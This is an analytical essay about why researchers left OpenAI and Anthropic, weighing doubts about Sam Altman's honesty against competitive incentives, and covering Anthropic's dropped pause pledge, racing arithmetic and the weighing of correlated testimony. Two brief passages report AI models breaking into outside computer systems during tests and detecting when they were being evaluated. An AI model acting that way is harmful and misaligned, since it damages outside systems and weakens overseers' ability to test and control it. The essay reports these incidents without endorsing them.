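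Amodei was also fighting for control of the company's research. Sutskever recalled in his deposition that Amodei had wanted to run all of it and to have Brockman fired. He faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. Sutskever didn't know the exact terms, but he thought them unfair and said Altman should have refused outright. So Amodei, who now leads OpenAI's closest competitor, was writing about a man who had kept him waiting for an answer. In November 2023, days after the board fired Altman, the remaining directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, but the talks ended almost at once.

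Amodei has been more guarded in public. Without naming Altman, he said in a 2025 interview that a company's leaders have to be trustworthy people with sincere motives. He argued that someone who works for a dishonest leader is only contributing to something bad, however good the technical work. As a rule for deciding whether to resign, his argument makes the leader's character decisive, which is a stronger claim than Kokotajlo or Saunders made.

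### Markov's declaration

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court to accept a brief supporting Musk's case (Reuters, *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure*, 2025). One of them, the researcher Todor Markov, also filed a three-page declaration in which he called Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees", according to Fortune (2025).

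The Decoder quotes Markov as saying that the events around the exit agreements led him to his view that Altman "directly lied." Altman had said he didn't know about the threat to people's equity, and documents with his signature then appeared. But the signature is only limited evidence of what he knew. Although Markov may have had other reasons, these events alone don't establish that claim.

Markov had joined Anthropic by the time he signed. The judge refused the brief because it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then before her. OpenAI therefore had no occasion to question him about it, so his signed statement is weaker evidence than the trial testimony.

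### The New Yorker's investigation

For their April 2026 article, Farrow and Andrew Marantz spoke to more than a hundred people close to Altman, and to Altman more than a dozen times. People in Silicon Valley had wondered for years whether Sutskever's memo contained a decisive secret. Marantz said they found "not one smoking gun" but an accumulation of smaller things.

Some of these were trivial. Colleagues remembered Altman claiming to be a champion table tennis player and then turning out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman thought he had probably been joking. Others were serious. Senior people had considered selling AGI to the highest international bidder and playing China, Russia and the United States off against each other, and some employees threatened to quit over it. OpenAI replied that this was one of many ideas it had considered, and it never carried it out. Even if the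 critics described that plan correctly, it shows poor judgment more than dishonesty.

Farrow said that most of the reporters' sources felt they couldn't rely on what Altman told them. That is a large share, but readers don't know how the reporters chose whom to speak to, and many of the sources were anonymous, as Wright (2026) pointed out in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*. The reporters also found that rivals were spreading lurid stories about Altman's private life, and after months of checking they found nothing to support the worst of them. Some of the stories came from intermediaries whom Musk was paying. People in the industry were evidently willing to spread falsehoods about Altman, so anonymous charges that he lied also need some caution. But the reporters discarded the stories they couldn't support, so they had probably been careful with the ones they kept. Pixel Envy's *The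 New Yorker Profiles Sam Altman* called the article "carefully adjudicated" and was critical of how often Altman couldn't remember.

The jury did not hear about any of this from the article, because the judge stopped Molo when he tried to bring it up.

Altman called the New Yorker article incendiary in a blog post he wrote after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. He also conceded part of the case against him, writing that he was "not proud of being conflict-averse" and that this had caused great pain for himself and OpenAI. He said he had handled the conflict with the old board badly, and he apologised to people he had hurt, as TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reported.

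Farrow found it plausible that Altman tells people what they want to hear because he dislikes disappointing them. He came away thinking that Altman wasn't a villain and often believed what he was saying while he said it. A false statement that Altman believed isn't a lie in the strict sense, but that makes little practical difference to a colleague who relied on it.

### From misled colleagues to decisions about AGI

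Suppose the witnesses are broadly right. To conclude that Altman will probably act irresponsibly when AGI arrives, a critic needs to accept four things:

1. Altman repeatedly misled the people he worked with.
2. He did so because of a lasting trait.
3. The trait will affect how he decides about AGI.
4. Its effect will be bad enough to make those decisions irresponsible.

Good evidence for the first claim does not establish the last. Suppose a reader is 90 per cent sure of the first claim, 80 per cent sure of the second if the first is true, and 60 per cent sure of each of the other two if the claims before it are true. The chance that all four hold is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 26 per cent. The chance that Altman acts irresponsibly could still be higher, since he might do so for reasons unrelated to honesty.

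The second claim is stronger than it was in 2024. The complaints run from 2017 to 2023 and come from people in different positions, some of whom were on bad terms with each other. Altman's defence, that he tends to avoid conflict, also supports the claim, because that tendency is a lasting trait. He says he is trying to improve, and he may have done so.

On the third, his milder explanation is still a reason for concern. If a dangerous result came in shortly before a release, a responsible chief executive would have to tell investors, partners and his own staff that the release was off. A man who can't bear to disappoint people would find that very hard. But Altman can refuse people when he wants to. He resisted Musk's demand for control of OpenAI in 2017, when Musk was its main source of money, and he is proud of it.

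The fourth is the weakest. Honesty doesn't guarantee good judgment, and an evasive executive may still delay a dangerous model. Murati, who had more direct experience of Altman's evasions than almost anyone, preferred keeping him to letting the company collapse. She made that choice during a crisis, so it doesn't show that she trusted him with AGI, but it does show that someone can believe the charge of dishonesty without thinking he has to go.

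A critic can also argue from the same evidence without predicting what Altman will decide. As McCauley explained in her testimony, OpenAI's nonprofit board could control the company only if executives kept it informed. Likewise, a safety board can't review a model it never sees because someone has said no review is necessary. Whether or not the chief executive's judgment is sound, the people meant to check it can't if he gives them false information. This argument seems more convincing to me, and it applies to ordinary products as much as to AGI. Its best single example is still Murati's account of GPT-4 Turbo, which nobody on the lawyers' side has publicly confirmed.

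The evidence about Altman also doesn't help much in predicting who would replace him. Sutskever wanted him gone, but predicted in his deposition that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at gaining and using power. He compared picking that person to "choosing between different politicians" and thought a saint would find it very hard to get the job.

### Who made the charge?

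Most of the people who left in 2024 over lost confidence made no claim about Altman's character, even after they were free to. All Global News' *Ex-OpenAI Staffers Oppose For-Profit Transition* lists Kokotajlo, Saunders, Krueger and Rosie Campbell among the signers of the 2025 brief. The Decoder headlined its article as though the former employees were jointly saying that Altman had misled them, but only Markov wrote the sentence about low integrity.

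Campbell had the best opportunity to criticize Altman's honesty, since Musk's lawyers called her as a witness and such a remark would have suited them. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified that OpenAI had become more commercial, that she worried about the new directors' lack of safety experience, and that she left when the company was dissolving her team and she saw no other job there that she wanted.

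| Person | Claim about Altman's character | Reason given for leaving OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Made it himself, in private notes | In public, a general remark about leaders' sincerity |
| Sutskever | Made it himself, in the memo and under oath | A new idea that suited a new company better |
| Markov | Made it himself, in a signed declaration | None stated in the declaration's published extracts |
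| Saunders | Marcus attributed it to him, in a summary of three people's views | Lost faith that OpenAI would decide responsibly by itself |
| Kokotajlo | None under his own name; readers may infer one from the joint brief | Lost confidence in how OpenAI would behave around AGI |
| Leike | None; Salib counted him among those who had lost trust in the leaders | Disagreement over priorities |
| Krueger | None; she signed the joint brief | Concerns about processes and accountability |
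| Campbell | None, even as Musk's witness | The end of her team and of the work she wanted to do |

Sutskever's case is the oddest because he believed in 2023 that Altman lied persistently, yet wrote on leaving in May 2024 that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI under Altman. He may have changed his mind or been polite. He explained in court that he had supported Altman's return because he wanted to save the company, which suggests that his public statements in that period left out some of what he thought.

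Toner has given both kinds of explanation under oath. In September 2024, ten months after voting to remove Altman, she testified to the same Senate subcommittee as Saunders. She said in her opening statement that AI companies were asking for trust while "profit incentives and unrelenting market pressure" drove their decisions, and she did not mention Altman's honesty (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). At the trial, where the lawyers wanted to know why the board had fired him, she talked about his candour. The two explanations can both be true, since she was answering different questions.

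## Is the doubt about the leaders or about their incentives?

Toner's two explanations imply different remedies. If OpenAI's problem is Altman's character, a more honest chief executive would fix the problem. If it is money and competition, a new chief executive would face the same pressures, and staff would keep losing confidence.

Altman was out of the job for only five days in 2023, so OpenAI's history can't settle whether the doubt is about him or his incentives. The closest thing to a test is another frontier AI company, with a different leader and many of the same pressures. If people leave that company with the same complaint, Altman's character can't be the whole explanation.

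### The letter of June 2024

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter from June 2024, contains the earliest full version of the incentive claim. It had 13 signatories, seven named and six anonymous. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had earlier been at Anthropic. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

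The signatories began with risks that AI companies had themselves acknowledged, including human extinction, and hoped that scientists, policymakers and the public could help reduce them. But effective oversight costs a company money, so the company has a reason to avoid it. It can also do so fairly easily, because it knows far more than outsiders about what its systems can do and how well its safeguards work. The signatories wrote that companies had only weak obligations to share such information with governments and none to share it with civil society.

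Employees knew some of it too, but confidentiality agreements prevented them from telling anyone except the company they were worried about. Ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, and many of these risks involved nothing illegal.

This argument applies even to honest leaders. A scrupulous chief executive would still know more than the regulator and lose time and money to inspections. But the argument explains only why a company might resist oversight, and a careful company might do that too. Many restaurants with clean kitchens dislike hygiene inspections. The signatories also wrote only that companies can't "all be relied upon" to share information voluntarily, which allows that some might.

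The signatories gave references for the risks but none for the companies' incentive to avoid oversight. Companies plausibly prefer less oversight, but it is harder to show that no unusual form of corporate governance can overcome that preference. The signatories' best example was probably OpenAI's board, which had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023 but couldn't make the dismissal last once employees and investors objected. That is only one case, and the board's clumsiness may have been part of the reason the dismissal didn't last.

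### Why a well-meaning leader might race

Steven Adler, who had led safety work on OpenAI's products, left late in 2024 after four years and explained why in January 2025. According to Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, he called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble" and thought the companies were stuck in "a really bad equilibrium". In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation where nobody gains by changing course alone. Adler argued that even if one company wants to develop AGI responsibly, others can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to go faster. He asked the companies to be candid about what regulation would stop this.

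On the day Adler posted this, Altman responded to a strong new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He called it "invigorating to have a new competitor" and said OpenAI would bring forward some releases. A rival's progress therefore changed OpenAI's schedule, but Altman's remark is not evidence that it also shortened any safety test.

Saunders (2024) published *Principles for the AGI Race* on 30 August, a few weeks before he testified to the Senate. In it, he counted a company as racing when it does something that would be bad for everyone else and justifies it by saying the world is better off if the company wins. An executive who skips a test purely for profit isn't racing in this sense. The justification appeals to people who think they are more responsible than their competitors.

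Competition can lead a good person to hurry, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a chief executive cares only about preventing a disaster. If her company works carefully, it has a 20 per cent chance of building AGI before its rival, and its AGI would have a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If it hurries, those chances rise to 70 per cent and 15 per cent. She thinks her rival's AGI would have a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

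| Her choice | Disaster from her own AGI | Disaster from the rival's AGI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work carefully | 20% × 5% = 1% | 80% × 30% = 24% | 25% |
| Hurry | 70% × 15% = 10.5% | 30% × 30% = 9% | 19.5% |

The leader chooses to hurry, which makes her own system three times as dangerous but is the right decision given her assumptions. If the board replaced her with someone equally well-meaning who shared those assumptions, that person would make the same decision.

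But the decision depends on her opinion of the rival. If she thought the rival had a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster, she would work carefully, because the total risk would be 13 per cent if she did and 15 per cent if she hurried. The two choices carry equal risk when she puts the rival's chance at 19 per cent. Two honest leaders under identical pressure could therefore act differently because one of them thinks worse of the competition. If the rival's chief executive is exactly like her and equally suspicious, both will hurry, and the total risk will be 15 per cent, when it would have been 5 per cent if both had worked carefully.

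A race explains why a leader would be tempted to behave badly, but the leader still has to estimate how dangerous the rival is, and can try to find out or negotiate. This is a problem for anyone who says a race would make almost any leader behave badly.

### Saunders's eight principles

Saunders wrote his principles partly to constrain those choices. He thought it was dangerous for people who may be biased, misinformed or influenced by colleagues to just choose whatever seems likely to have the best consequences. His example was the Manhattan Project, where good scientists started building a bomb to stop Hitler and continued after he was no longer likely to get one.

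Two of the principles concern decisions that might lead to disaster. One is that the people making them should seek the broadest legitimate authority they can, and at least involve someone with no money or power at stake. The other is that they should not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. Saunders suggested that benefits ten times the costs might be enough, if independent reviewers had checked the case and a tenfold error was unlikely.

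He added four more for a company that is racing. It should write down in advance when it would stop, keep accurate information about its rivals, weigh the harm of a rival's victory against the risk of racing, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. A company that stopped could keep its staff working on making its models reliable instead of more capable.

The last two principles concern power. One is that nobody should give power to people or structures that no one can hold to account. The other is that people should notice when they can no longer uphold their own principles, and Saunders thought the safest default in that case was to leave.

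Saunders began thinking about this when OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework. The framework had a "Critical" level for systems that could endanger humanity as a whole, but the first draft didn't say whether OpenAI would release one. Saunders recalls a senior executive asking whether he couldn't imagine a situation where he would want to release one. He and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release such systems until the company had reduced the risk, and OpenAI adopted it. He gave the company credit for that, but the chief executive remained the main decision-maker and could override the safety advisers.

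The executive's question wasn't cynical, since someone who trusts his own company's judgment will naturally want to keep the option open. Saunders objected that OpenAI would be taking the risk on behalf of people it hadn't asked. That objection applies to any company, including one with excellent leaders.

He doubted the leaders' intentions as well as their incentives. In the same essay he wrote that after the board crisis of November 2023 he had lost trust in the old board's ability to govern and no longer trusted that OpenAI's leadership "was acting in good faith". The exit agreements, which he encountered only on leaving, "broke my trust completely". He didn't name Altman in either remark, but good faith depends on people's intentions, and competition alone doesn't make people act in bad faith. Eighteen days later, he told senators about incentives across the whole industry, the part of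 his view that a law could address.

### Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, 27, had worked at two AI companies and could compare them. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model absorbs vast quantities of data. He had spent most of three years at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, which he considered more cautious, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). He resigned from Anthropic after four months, in a series of posts on X on 8 September 2026. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that more than 100 million people had seen the posts by the next day.

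He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people and can build its own successors. He expected superhuman systems soon that could hack anything and gain real power. He said people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that he thought a private company should not be the one to start the final stage, and that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He was leaving the industry himself, and he told researchers at other companies to think about what the next few years would feel like and whether to stay quiet or call for different conditions.

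Coxon found different faults in OpenAI and Anthropic. His complaint that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", as Calcalist quotes it, is a criticism of people, and a leader who cared about the stakes could address it by hiring differently or talking about the danger more often. In his account, Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes but raced because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly, which is almost exactly how Saunders had defined racing two years earlier.

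If Coxon is right, replacing OpenAI's leaders with people as worried as Anthropic's leaders would improve OpenAI's understanding of the danger but might not slow the company down at all.

He softened the accusation in interviews. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared for the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". According to *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026), he also told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" of the two.

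Coxon objected to Anthropic being in the AI race at all. The Straits Times reported that he considered the company's efforts genuine but believed that no company could responsibly develop AI beyond human level without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. On that view, Anthropic could be the most responsible company in the race and still not be acting responsibly.

Coxon's statement is therefore a forecast, like Kokotajlo's, but he gave a reason for it. The reason doesn't support wording as strong as his, because pressure to race tempts a company to cut corners but doesn't force it to, and he hadn't seen the company he was leaving do so. He also told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. This is the mistake in the invented example, where an exaggerated fear of the rival makes hurrying look right.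 Anthropic's leaders could correct it without a new law by finding out how close and how careless their competitors are.

Besides citing competition, he said models were becoming harder to monitor as they improved and could now often detect when they were being tested. This made him less willing to rely on a company that might later be pressured to skip checks.

Coxon came closest to questioning anyone's honesty when he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", in a post reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red on AI’s potential* (2026). He thought they were more frightened in private. This accuses a large group of understatement, which is quite different from Markov's statement that Altman had lied to employees. It also doesn't fit Amodei very well, since he has written at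 length about AI's dangers. Five days after Coxon resigned, Amodei himself made a harsher charge in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), saying that "For too long the industry lied" about the risks.

Coxon's four months at Anthropic were a short time to judge its leaders, particularly since he trained models and didn't work on safety or policy. He knew OpenAI much better, and he was harder on it than on Anthropic. He still had a stake in OpenAI and left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, so his financial interest, if it influenced him at all, should have made him kinder to OpenAI.

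### The answers from inside

Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, agreed with Coxon about the danger but not entirely about the company. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him as believing that Anthropic "is trying its best" but is not clearly on track to align superintelligence. He thought the risk from current models was low. Someone who had lost confidence in the leaders' intentions would be unlikely to say that they were trying their best. He was writing as an employee, but he had just publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, so he doesn't seem to have chosen his words to please the company.

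Saunders would find it hard to reconcile Hubinger's estimate with continuing the work. He wrote that a one-in-a-thousand chance of doom would probably have been too high for the first nuclear test. Hubinger's estimate is more than a hundred times larger, though it covers ten years and every developer in the world, while Saunders was considering a single decision. To satisfy Saunders's second principle, Anthropic would need overwhelming evidence that its own work reduces the total risk, and Hubinger's statement that the company is trying its best isn't such evidence.

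Replying in a personal capacity, Marks said many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down". As far as there was a plan, it was to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's systems.

The two reasons Marks gave for carrying on, commercial pressure and fear of rivals, need different treatment. If the companies came to trust one another, or signed an agreement that each could verify, the fear of less responsible rivals would shrink. The commercial incentive would remain, because a better model earns money even if every competitor is trustworthy. Each leader would therefore still have a reason to cheat on a slowdown that depended only on trust between them.

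Anthropic had issued no corporate response by 9 September. According to Gonzales, it later told WIRED that it had consistently acknowledged both the benefits and the dangers of AI. It has also argued that legally enforceable mechanisms could help competing companies coordinate. Coxon similarly suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic start by agreeing to restrict self-improving AI, and that international agreements might follow.

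Amodei (2026) answered at greater length in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks more acute, and that companies must improve their models more slowly. According to paddo, he told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Paddo thought they agreed only about the problem. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, while Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training and proposed that Anthropic set its own pace while outside evaluators observed.

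The incentive claim, which Amodei accepted as chief executive, partly excuses him because it implies that others in his place would do much the same. It also gives outsiders a reason not to rely on him, since his sincerity offers little reassurance if the position corrupts almost anyone. Karpf (2026) drew this second conclusion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He agreed that commercial incentives were driving a race, and pointed out that Amodei's company was currently winning it and heading for a stock market listing. He was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but still thought people should stop entrusting him with so much power.

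Karpf also noted that Altman and Elon Musk had responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. The three have been bitter rivals, and their agreement is what one would expect if each was willing to slow down provided the others did too. But they gave up nothing by agreeing, and leaders with no intention of slowing down might have said the same.

By November Amodei was resisting the stronger version of the claim. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and by the societies that govern it. His examples were how carefully a company trains a model and whether it is "willing (or required)" to hold the model back when something looks wrong. He has an interest in saying this, because the case for Anthropic's existence depends on it, but he is probably right. The more the leaders' choices matter, the more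 reasonable it is to ask about Amodei's character, as people have asked about Altman's.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

The most serious complaint about Anthropic's own conduct is that in February 2026 it removed from its safety policy a pledge to stop developing its models if it couldn't control their risks. According to The Straits Times, the company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and everybody would be less safe. The Next Web listed the change in its account of a widening gap between the company's warnings and its conduct.

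This is the kind of pledge Saunders meant by an exit strategy, and Anthropic gave it up for the reason he thought companies in a race would give. The episode is good evidence for the incentive claim because Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI largely over safety and its staff were unusually worried about AI, yet competition still made a burdensome promise look foolish to them.

The company's argument has some merit. If its rivals are more reckless, a unilateral halt could raise the total risk, as in the invented example. But Anthropic had rivals when it made the pledge and could have foreseen that a pause would help them. Either the leaders didn't think this through, or they came to believe that the competition was closer or more dangerous than before. Either way, employees who had relied on the pledge learned that the company would keep it only until competition made that too difficult.

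Amodei's history allows a comparison of the same person in two jobs. At OpenAI he fought to keep the charter's promise to stop and assist, but as head of his own company he presided over the removal of a promise to stop. His new position may have changed him.

A more charitable explanation is that someone could consistently support OpenAI's promise and abandon a halt at Anthropic. OpenAI promised to make way for a project it considered safe, while a halt at Anthropic would have made way for companies Anthropic considered careless. This explanation depends on Anthropic being right about its rivals, which brings the argument back to the "paranoia" Coxon described.

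OpenAI moved in the same direction when Altman's 2026 statement of principles left out the promise to stop and assist. Two companies with very different leaders have now dropped a commitment to stand aside, so it's unlikely that each did so because of its own leader's personality.

That summer, both companies paused some training after their models broke into outside computer systems during tests. Anthropic was evidently still willing to pause after dropping its pledge, and leaders accepting a delay under competitive pressure is some evidence against an incentive claim. But the evidence is weak. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks, and both companies had just had an embarrassing incident to explain, which gave even a purely selfish executive a temporary reason to look careful.

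In an earlier dispute over SB 1047, the California safety bill, Saunders and Kokotajlo held Anthropic up as a better example than OpenAI on 22 August 2024. Eight days later Saunders criticised Anthropic for persuading legislators to remove a proposed Frontier Model Division from the bill. He had hoped this state body would recruit experts and represent the public when companies made dangerous decisions. Anthropic objected that the division had too vague a mandate and might harm start-ups or impede innovation. Saunders replied that the division would only have advised the state's attorney general, and that Anthropic could have proposed a better design.

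He also disliked Anthropic's suggestion that companies sceptical of catastrophic risk could choose not to guard against it "at their own peril". If those companies were wrong, other people would be in peril too. Still, he saw some good faith in Anthropic's willingness to reconsider the amended bill, and thought OpenAI's position was "much worse".

Both companies resisted some oversight, roughly as the June letter would lead one to expect. The letter doesn't explain why one negotiated over the details and ended up mildly favourable while the other opposed the bill outright. Amodei has since called for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced models before release, which sets him apart from the rest of the industry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). He could sincerely want such a rule while dropping a pledge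 that binds only Anthropic, because a rule that binds every competitor puts him at less of a disadvantage.

### Departures that were not about the leaders

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team until February 2026, the month the company dropped its pledge. In his farewell letter he wrote that he had often seen how hard it is to live by one's values, in himself, in society at large and in the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He also warned of a series of interconnected crises and said he hoped to study poetry. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* took the remark about pressures as a hint that Anthropic might not be living up to its image, and made fun of how vague the rest of the letter was.

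In the passages that Gizmodo quotes, he blamed no leader and gave no example of anyone yielding to the pressures. He may have been thinking of the pledge, but he could equally have meant something as ordinary as deadlines. If his letter supports either explanation, it supports incentives, though his criticism is unusually mild because he included himself among the people who find the pressures hard to resist. Counting the letter as a case of lost confidence in Anthropic's leaders would be a mistake.

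Alex Turner of Google DeepMind had a concrete complaint about leaders, but it concerned contracts with the US government, not how they would handle AGI. Nolan reported that Meta employees were among the signers of the July 2026 letter asking for tools to slow the automation of AI development. Their request fits the view that no company can safely slow down alone. It doesn't show what they think of Mark Zuckerberg, any more than Marks's signature shows a low opinion of Amodei, who also signed, according to The Straits Times.

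| Person | Company | Doubt about the leaders | Doubt about incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders | OpenAI, left February 2024 | Yes, about their good faith | Yes, across the industry |
| Adler | OpenAI, left late 2024 | None in his January 2025 posts | Yes; rivals push even a well-meaning company |
| Sharma | Anthropic, left February 2026 | None in the quoted parts of his letter | Loosely, as "pressures" |
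| Turner | Google DeepMind, left 2026 | Yes, over government contracts | Not his main complaint |
| Coxon | OpenAI, then Anthropic, left September 2026 | Many at OpenAI don't grasp the stakes; executives understate their fears | Yes, his main reason |
| Hubinger | Anthropic, stayed | No; the company is "trying its best" | Not stated in his reply |
| Marks | Anthropic, stayed | None stated | Yes, money and fear of rivals |

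### How far the comparison goes

People at both OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies are moving too fast because of competition. This complaint has recurred under different leaders, and replacing Altman would probably not remove it. But the accusations of deceit and bad faith come overwhelmingly from OpenAI, and Coxon, who had worked at both companies, did not repeat them about Anthropic. Leaders seem to have more influence over whether employees believe what the company tells them than over whether it races its competitors.

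An outside assessment suggests the same. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded the companies' safety practices in summer 2026. Gonzales reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, under different leaders, got slightly different overall grades (a C+ and a C) but the same D+ for existential safety. The grades rest on the institute's judgment and cover evidence only up to 3 June. The low mark for existential safety may also have nothing to do with incentives, since nobody yet knows how to align superintelligence. But a well-meaning leader with no competitors could wait until someone did, which is hard for a company in a race.

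The companies also differ in ways that have nothing to do with their leaders. Anthropic attracts staff who already like its approach. They may trust Amodei because he deserves it, or because people who wouldn't have trusted him never applied. OpenAI's staff had been through a boardroom crisis and the discovery of the exit agreements, either of which might have turned them against an average chief executive. Anthropic was also heading for a very valuable stock market listing in 2026, and employees with shares may have kept their doubts private because they had a lot of money at stake.

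Most of the OpenAI departures also happened two years before Coxon's. By September 2026, AI systems were much more capable and had broken into real companies, so someone could fear the race without having an opinion of the people running it. Coxon is the only one of those who resigned to have compared the two companies from the inside at about the same time, but he had spent only four months at one of them.

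The two companies are also not independent examples. Amodei learned the business at OpenAI, and the belief that a responsible company must stay at the frontier was in OpenAI's charter before Anthropic was founded on it. This shared belief, and not only competition, might explain why they behave similarly. A leader who didn't hold it might behave differently under the same pressure.

Even replacing OpenAI's chief executive might give a misleading answer. Sutskever expected the job to go to someone very good at gaining and using power. If boards and investors keep choosing people of that kind, each new leader will disappoint the staff in much the same way. The job will then seem to be the cause, even though the cause may be the kind of person chosen for it.

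## How much weight should an outsider give such a statement?

Outsiders have to judge these statements without seeing most of the evidence. The confidentiality terms Kokotajlo accepted on joining OpenAI still bind him, so readers can't examine what he saw and decide whether they would have lost confidence too. A patient is in a similar position if her doctor moves his family to another hospital and won't say why. She can't read the hospital's records, but she can ask how much trouble the move caused him, what he was able to see there, and whether other doctors have done the same.

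### What Kokotajlo gave up

When Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, he understood from the paperwork that he would lose his vested equity after 60 days. A forum user called simeon_c then suggested that donors might repay him. Kokotajlo replied that the equity had probably been at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth, counting the equity itself.

Kokotajlo told The New York Times, in a report that the NZ Herald reprinted, that the equity was worth about $1.7 million. If that was 85 per cent of the family's wealth, they had about $2 million in all and were prepared to end up with $300,000. TIME's profile of him values the equity alone at about $2 million. Neither figure is exact, because OpenAI's shares had no daily market price.

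In the end he kept the equity. On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). But people who hold shares in a private company can't always sell them, and Vox reported that OpenAI's incorporation papers let it decide who could take part in its occasional share sales. A spokesperson said former employees had been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company didn't expect this to change.

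The sacrifice still counts as evidence, because Kokotajlo thought the money was gone when he refused. Someone who trusted OpenAI's leaders, or didn't much care about them, would hardly have given up $1.7 million to be free to criticise them. So he was almost certainly sincere in April and in his remarks to Vox on 17 May. People who have criticised OpenAI since 23 May have not faced the same threat, and his sacrifice is no evidence of their sincerity.

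Kokotajlo's refusal also doesn't show that he was right. People have given away their savings because they sincerely expected the world to end on a particular date. Kokotajlo put the chance that advanced AI will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent. Anyone who believes that will care less about money than most people do, so the refusal shows how strongly he held his beliefs.

Kokotajlo also gave up money to stay free to speak, though he wrote in the forum discussion that he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say or whether the sacrifice was worth it. Signing would have had a drawback too. Another commenter argued that anyone bound by such an agreement with a major AI company should be ruled out of leading AI safety work, the field Kokotajlo planned to stay in.

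Aschenbrenner turned down a similar offer, refusing equity worth close to a million dollars rather than sign the exit documents, according to *OpenAI #8* on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi. But OpenAI had just dismissed him, in his view for warning the board about weak security. He can be sincere, and even correct, and still hold a grudge that affects how he describes the people who dismissed him.

### Access and past accuracy

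Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes after the board crisis, though it felt to him as if Altman and Brockman had been "consolidating power". His most important reason was the removal of the directors, which he was closer to than the public but did not see from the inside.

When he said that Microsoft had tested a model in India without the safety board's approval, Microsoft denied it and later largely conceded it. This one case gives outsiders some reason to believe him on facts they can't check, but it doesn't prove his other claims.

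Outsiders tend to guess badly at the secret reasons. In the forum discussion, someone asked what might make a person in Kokotajlo's position quit. One reader replied that OpenAI had changed its charter to allow military work, but another pointed out that the charter hadn't changed.

### Counting the people who left

Suppose OpenAI's leaders were responsible, but each of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that they weren't and leaving. On average three would leave, and there would be a 96 per cent chance of at least one departure. An outsider could therefore learn almost nothing about the leaders from a single resignation. By Kokotajlo's count, about 14 people left. That is far too many to attribute to chance if all 14 had lost confidence in the leaders and had decided independently, but nobody has established either condition.

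The 16 or so who stayed had presumably seen much the same things. Outsiders rarely hear from them, because contented employees don't publish their reasons for staying and unhappy ones could lose their jobs and shares by speaking out. Those who stay aren't neutral either. Kokotajlo told Goldman he wasn't surprised that AI companies decide it would be good for humanity if they won the race, because "that's the conclusion that is incentivized".

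He also said the departures weren't coordinated, but people can influence each other without coordinating. The NZ Herald's report says that the exits of Sutskever and Leike "galvanised" other former employees to speak out. Kokotajlo and Saunders organised and wrote some of their criticism together. Statisticians have a simple formula for witnesses like these. If the errors of any two of them have correlation *r*, then *n* witnesses are worth

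*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Five statements with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 5/3, or about 1.7. At that correlation even a thousand statements would be worth less than two. Nobody can measure *r* for a group of friends and colleagues, but it is surely well above zero.

Whether people talked to each other matters less when they report different things. Leike knew about his team's computing power and Saunders knew about security gaps, so their reports are two pieces of evidence even if they talked every day. An outsider can count each separate fact, but should give a shared conclusion only slightly more weight than if one person had reached it.

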